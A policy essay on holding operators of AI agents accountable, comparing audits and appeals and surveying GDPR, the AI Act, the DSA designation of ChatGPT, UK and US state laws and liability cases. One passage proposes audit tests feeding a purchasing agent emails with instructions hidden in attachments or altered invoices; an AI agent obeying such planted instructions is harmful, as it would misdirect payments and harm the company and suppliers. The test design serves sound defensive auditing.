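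The auditor should also create dangerous situations on purpose. The Commission's audit rules already mention tests in simulated environments and adversarial tests, in which the tester tries to make a system fail. Holznagel found little sign of ambitious testing in the first DSA audits and recalls that, under an earlier German law, testers sent platforms many reports to see how they responded. EY did run a modest test, trying out YouTube's contact options from an EU internet address.

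For the purchasing agent, an auditor could set up a test supplier that sends an invoice with a changed account number, an email with instructions hidden in an attachment, or a confirmation that contradicts an earlier one. If the agent pays the wrong account in 12 of 100 such tests, the company has a serious problem. But the published error rate should exclude these tests, because the auditor chose them for their difficulty. The agent's rate of paying the wrong account in practice depends on how often someone sends it such an invoice.

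### Individual appeals or oversight of the whole system

An operator with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on audits and how much on complaints. Lawyers have debated the same question about platforms. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that the more important choices come before any individual case, when a platform designs its systems and decides which kinds of mistake to tolerate. She says lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a series of individual cases that fair hearings can put right. Appeals correct some results but don't change those design choices, so she thinks regulators should put more effort into overseeing how the whole system works.

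Abiri puts more weight on each person's right to reasons and a credible review, and the supplier of order 7731 would probably agree. An affected person may also know something an auditor wouldn't think to check, such as a phone call in which the buyer agreed to a later delivery.

Audits and complaints can each catch errors that the other misses. An audit can find errors that nobody complained about, but it misses any that fall outside its definition of an error. For example, an auditor who only checks whether cancellations followed the company's rule will approve them even if the rule itself breaches a supplier's contract. That problem may go unnoticed until the supplier complains.

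Whether the complaints desk or the audit does more to reduce mistakes per hour of work depends largely on whether the mistakes share a cause. In the invented example, reviewers spent 150 hours on 600 complaints and corrected 90 errors, or one every hour and 40 minutes. The auditor spent 675 hours and found 48, or one every 14 hours. But if the 30 errors with ambiguous dates all came from the same fault, fixing it would prevent about 324 wrong cancellations in the next six months, or about one for every two hours of auditing, and would keep preventing them after that. If the 48 errors had 48 different causes, the complaints desk would be a much better use of the time.

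Agents probably make more mistakes with a shared cause than human staff do, because every copy of an agent reads dates the same way. This makes Douek's argument stronger for agents. The case for appeals is stronger when one person has a lot at stake, since preventing the next mistake doesn't help someone who has already lost a job or a month's income.

The evidence from platforms favours appeals over audits in one respect, because platforms have reversed about 50 million decisions after internal complaints, while the published audits don't show whether auditing led platforms to make fewer wrong decisions. KPMG found that the share of negative grades fell from 11% to 6% in a year, but those grades measure compliance with duties and can change sharply. Wikipedia passed on all 77 duties in the first round and had the highest share of negative grades in the second, with the same auditor. Part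 of that change comes from the counting method, because Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles and KPMG counted each grade once for every duty in the article.

Appeals can also improve the system itself, as they did in Fiala and Husovec's laboratory experiment, although the rulings there were binding. But the poor record of the DSA audits may reflect how the companies choose auditors and set benchmarks more than any limit of auditing itself. As far as the published reports show, nobody has yet tried random sampling with blind review on these platforms under the DSA.

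An operator can combine auditing with dispute handling. The auditor should pass the 48 wrong cancellations to the disputes desk, which can compensate those suppliers without waiting for them to complain. The company can then use software to compare the agent's reading of every ambiguous date, including those in orders cancelled without notice, with the supplier's earlier confirmations. Where they differ, an employee checks the order and contacts the supplier.

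## Checking the design against existing law

A company that traces and pays suppliers who never complained does more than the law requires. For some other decisions, the law already requires much of the design set out so far: a record, reasons, notice, human review, a remedy and an audit. A rejected job applicant can demand several of these, but the supplier of order 7731 can demand very few, even if the same AI model made both decisions.

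The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law. The AI Act is a 2024 EU law that regulates AI systems by risk. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes on an official list.

| Element | Who must provide it | Law | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Makers and users of listed high-risk AI, for at least six months | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
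| Record | Californian employers that use automated decision tools, for four years | State civil rights regulations | 1 October 2025 |
| Reasons | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by software alone | GDPR, Article 15 | 25 May 2018 |
| Reasons | Users of listed high-risk AI | AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| Notice | UK organisations that make significant decisions about people by software alone | UK GDPR, Article 22C | 5 February 2026 |
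| Notice | Businesses that use software for consequential decisions about consumers in Colorado | SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
| Human oversight | Makers and users of listed high-risk AI | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human review | Organisations covered by the GDPR, the UK GDPR or the Colorado law | GDPR, Article 22; UK GDPR, Article 22C; SB 26-189 | 2018, 2026 and 2027 |
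| Remedy | Anyone who breaks a contract or causes damage by breaching the GDPR | Contract law; GDPR, Article 82 | Already in force |
| Audit | Very large platforms and search engines | DSA, Article 37 | Four months after designation |
| Audit | Large developers of frontier AI | Illinois SB 315 | 2028 |

### Decisions about people under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

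An operator might try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Noguera explains in an introductory note that the case concerned scores predicting whether credit applicants will be able to pay. SCHUFA produced the scores, but lenders decided who got a loan. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it, according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*.

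By the same reasoning, a job applicant could challenge an agent's ranking if the manager nearly always follows it. A software firm that runs the agent for the employer may owe the applicant these duties too. This argument doesn't require a ruling that mentions AI agents, though a court could decide that a ranking differs from a credit score.

Regulators have begun to apply the SCHUFA ruling. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

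In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what counts as an explanation, in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the organisation has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, but it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that trade secrets can be handled in closed proceedings.

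The statement that quoted "09/06/2026" next to the agent's reading of it would probably meet this standard. The notice about "current purchasing requirements" would not, because it doesn't identify any data.

The GDPR protects living people, not companies, so the supplier's legal form determines whether it has any of these rights. The wording of Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission proposed a more permissive version in November 2025. Anyone drafting rules should check the proposal's current status.

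### The AI Act's postponed rules

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a company buys a hiring agent from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the company is the deployer.

Article 12 requires the provider to build a high-risk system that logs events automatically. Under Article 14, the design must let people understand and override the system's output and stop the system. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. The deployer must also assign oversight to competent people and tell people when it uses a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

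These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the start for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and moves the start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

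Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a statement of reasons. It entitles a person to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only when the decision is based on a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

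The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Section 1, which doesn't apply yet, so a deployer can argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The amended Article 111 supports that argument, because it exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then unless the design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant rejected today should rely on the GDPR and cite Article 86 only as a second argument.

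Under the exemption for older systems, a hiring agent released in November 2027 stays outside these rules until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems have to comply by August 2030. Software firms often give an agent a new model or new tools. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether such an update counts as a significant change, a term the amending articles don't define.

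Article 50 already applies, and it requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This could help a supplier whose employee exchanges emails with a purchasing agent, but it would hardly help with order 7731, because the agent cancelled that order through an ordering system without interacting with a person.

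Article 85 of the AI Act lets companies as well as people complain to a regulator about breaches of the Act. If the maker of an AI model also makes the agent, the complaint will usually go to the European Commission's AI Office, which can inspect premises, order access to the system and make the company keep documents. If a software firm built the purchasing agent on another company's model, a national authority is normally responsible. The supplier could not complain under Article 85 just because the agent misread a date, since that is not a breach of the Act.

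### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that meets the legal definition. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for the search function.

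OpenAI has four months to comply. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December, while the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives it as "by January 2027". Besides the yearly audits, the company will have to give approved researchers access to data. According to Slaughter and May, it must also assess risks to society every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

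It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. The Commission has looked at AI inside a designated service before. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok, the AI model on X.

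Suppose a user tells ChatGPT to cancel an order and it does so on the supplier's website. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* reads the designation as a test of what a service does. On that test, looking up the supplier's address counts as search, but cancelling the order falls outside the search engine.

The Commission might still treat the agent as a related system. OpenAI would then have to consider, for example, whether its agents put consumers' rights at risk across the EU. That could lead to better safeguards for everyone, but the supplier would get no notice, reasons or hearing.

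The DSA's rules on reasons and complaints wouldn't fill the gap, even if read broadly. The DSA leaves unclear whether search engines are hosting services. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that they are, and that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, give ChatGPT features of an online platform. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, a user whose custom GPT was removed could demand reasons and perhaps use a complaints system. But those duties concern material that users have stored with the service, and the order was stored in the supplier's system, not OpenAI's.

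### The UK's reform of automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced its Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

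An organisation may now use software alone to make most significant decisions about people. It must give them information about the decision and let them respond to it, get human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Most of these decisions are no longer prohibited, but the duty to inform people about them is explicit, which may help someone more than the prohibition did if they would otherwise never have learned that software made the decision.

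The action record also falls short of the UK test. In UK law, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", whereas the record's automation label depends on whether someone saw the action and could have stopped it. If an employee approves 200 cancellations in ten minutes, the record would treat them as human-reviewed, but they may well count as solely automated in law. The operator should therefore also store what the approver saw, how long they had it open and how often they refuse. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

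The ICO says in its report on AI agents that organisations stay responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. It also warns that long chains of suppliers can obscure who has which duty and make it harder for people to exercise their rights. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

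### Colorado, California and Illinois

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on transparency and individual rights. It covers software that materially influences consequential decisions about consumers in employment, housing, healthcare and some other listed areas, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

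Businesses will have to tell consumers beforehand that they use such software. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the decision, tell the person how to get more information about the data behind it, and offer meaningful human review on request, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado’s Repeal and Replacement*. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) quotes a broad definition of an adverse outcome that includes a materially worse price as well as reduced access to a service.

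The law is due to apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. Skadden says this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

California's privacy law covers similar decisions. Regulations in force since January 2026 apply to businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. By 1 January 2027, these businesses must give notice before using the software, explain decisions on request and let people opt out. A business can generally avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision, which gives it a good reason to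 set up the kind of disputes desk described earlier. "Work" includes independent contracting, so a freelance translator whom an agent drops could have these rights, but a company that sells perishable goods could not.

The design has gaps under both Colorado and California law. The supplier's notice came after the agent acted, but the operator of a hiring agent would also need to put a notice on the application form. The one-year storage period is too short for California employers, who must keep data from automated decision tools for four years.

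Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It resembles the laws in California and New York that make developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An auditor might learn a lot about how a developer manages the dangers of its models without learning how often a customer's purchasing agent wrongly cancels orders.

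### Who answers for an agent's actions

Even without special rules for AI, somebody is usually liable for what an agent does. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

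The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy to prove because Moffatt was a customer and had a screenshot of the answer. But it's hard to dispute the ruling's reasoning that a company that communicates with people through software is responsible for what it tells them.

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to apply agency law, the law on people who act for others, in a similar way. Courts are unlikely to treat the software as a legal actor, so they would ask whether the company or person that deployed it had authorised its conduct. Software vendors may be liable too. A US court let discrimination claims against Workday go ahead on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, though the decision did not find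 Workday liable.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. A contract between a vendor and a business customer can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't bind consumers.

Contract law gives our supplier its strongest claim. The agent cancelled the order from the company's account and within the agent's 5,000-euro limit, so the company could hardly deny that the cancellation was its own act. Unless the terms of the order allowed the company to cancel, it broke the contract and must compensate the supplier for its loss.

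Product liability law is much less useful to the supplier. The EU's new directive expressly treats software as a product, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged private property and lost private data, but companies can't claim for lost sales. If a defendant doesn't disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. That rule would suit disputes over agents well, and it works much like the assumption recommended earlier for dispute bodies, that a missing record would have hurt the operator's case.

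A website's owner may also have a claim against an agent that uses the site. In March 2026 a US federal court temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the users had asked the agent to log in. PYMNTS reported in June that the case was before an appeals court. An action record should therefore show separately what the user permitted and what the website's owner permitted.

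### People without a right to challenge

Rights to challenge an agent's action mostly depend on one of three conditions: the use is listed as high-risk, the action is a significant decision about a person, or the affected party has a contract with the operator. General-purpose agents can easily harm someone when none of these conditions is met. The table applies the three conditions to people and organisations from earlier examples, as if EU law covered them all.

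| Affected party | Listed high-risk use | Significant decision about a person | Contract with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected job applicant | Yes | Yes | Usually none |
| Supplier, if a company | No | No | Yes |
| Supplier, if a sole trader | No | Probably | Yes |
| Software maintainer attacked in a blog post | No | Doubtful | None |
| Police department that received a false tip | No | No | None |

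A sole trader would have a good case under the GDPR. The order data would be about an identifiable person, no employee saw the cancellation first, and EU regulators' guidelines give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. The company would also struggle to show that leaving the decision to software was necessary for the contract. The trader could demand human review and an explanation, and could also claim damages.

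If the same trader had set up a limited company the year before, only the contract claim would remain, even though the agent, the misread date and the spoiled goods would be the same. Lawmakers had reasons such as privacy and dignity to protect people more than companies, but those reasons have little to do with whether someone should be able to correct a misread date.

The maintainer could sue for defamation if the post was false, and could ask for personal data to be deleted. Both require finding out who ran the agent. The police in Philadelphia didn't even know that software was involved.

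### Whether agents need a new duty

Existing liability rules may be enough for most business disputes. The supplier has a contract and knows it lost the order. If the company is in another EU country, the supplier can use the European Small Claims Procedure, which covers claims of up to 5,000 euros, is mostly in writing and doesn't require a lawyer. If a clerk had cancelled the order, nobody would expect the law to guarantee the supplier reasons and a review.

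New duties would also fall on every small firm that lets an agent handle its email. The EU has just delayed its high-risk rules because compliance was harder than expected, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. A legislature that adds another complicated duty now might well have to delay it too.

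The weakness of relying on liability is that operators pay only for mistakes that people notice and pursue. In the invented audit, the purchasing agent made about 462 wrongful cancellations, and complaints led the company to correct 90 of them, or 19.5%. Cancelling one 4,000-euro order carried an expected loss of 80 euros that a 20-euro phone call would have avoided. If only 19.5% of wronged suppliers are ever paid, the company can expect to pay about 16 euros. It therefore saves money by not calling, even though the call would prevent a loss four times its cost.

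If clear notices led half of the wronged suppliers to claim, the company's expected cost would rise to 40 euros and the phone call would be worth making. The argument for a new duty is therefore strongest for a duty to give notice, because liability works badly without it. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* raises a related concern that reduced human oversight may let harm to users or third parties continue for longer before anyone detects and corrects it.

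Two differences also weaken the comparison with a clerk. A supplier can phone a clerk, who may remember the order and see the mistake. An agent's mistakes often share a cause, so a notice that exposes one mistake can protect many other suppliers.

A limited duty would avoid most of the burden. It could read: "If an AI agent causes a serious loss to someone outside the organisation, or takes an irreversible action against them, its operator must tell them, while they can still respond, what the agent did and why, name a person who can correct it, and keep the record for at least a year." The duty depends on the action's effect, so it would cover the incorporated supplier and the maintainer as well as the job applicant. An agent that sends delivery dates would rarely trigger it.

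Such a rule is hard to draft. It needs a threshold for "serious", and 500 euros matters more to a street trader than to a supermarket. The operator would also have to hold back any action that would be irreversible as soon as the agent took it. The duty doesn't include an outside dispute body or regular audits. A court can settle a dispute over one order, though slowly. The case for making both compulsory is stronger for operators whose agents decide thousands of applications or claims, because most of the people affected have too little at stake to sue.
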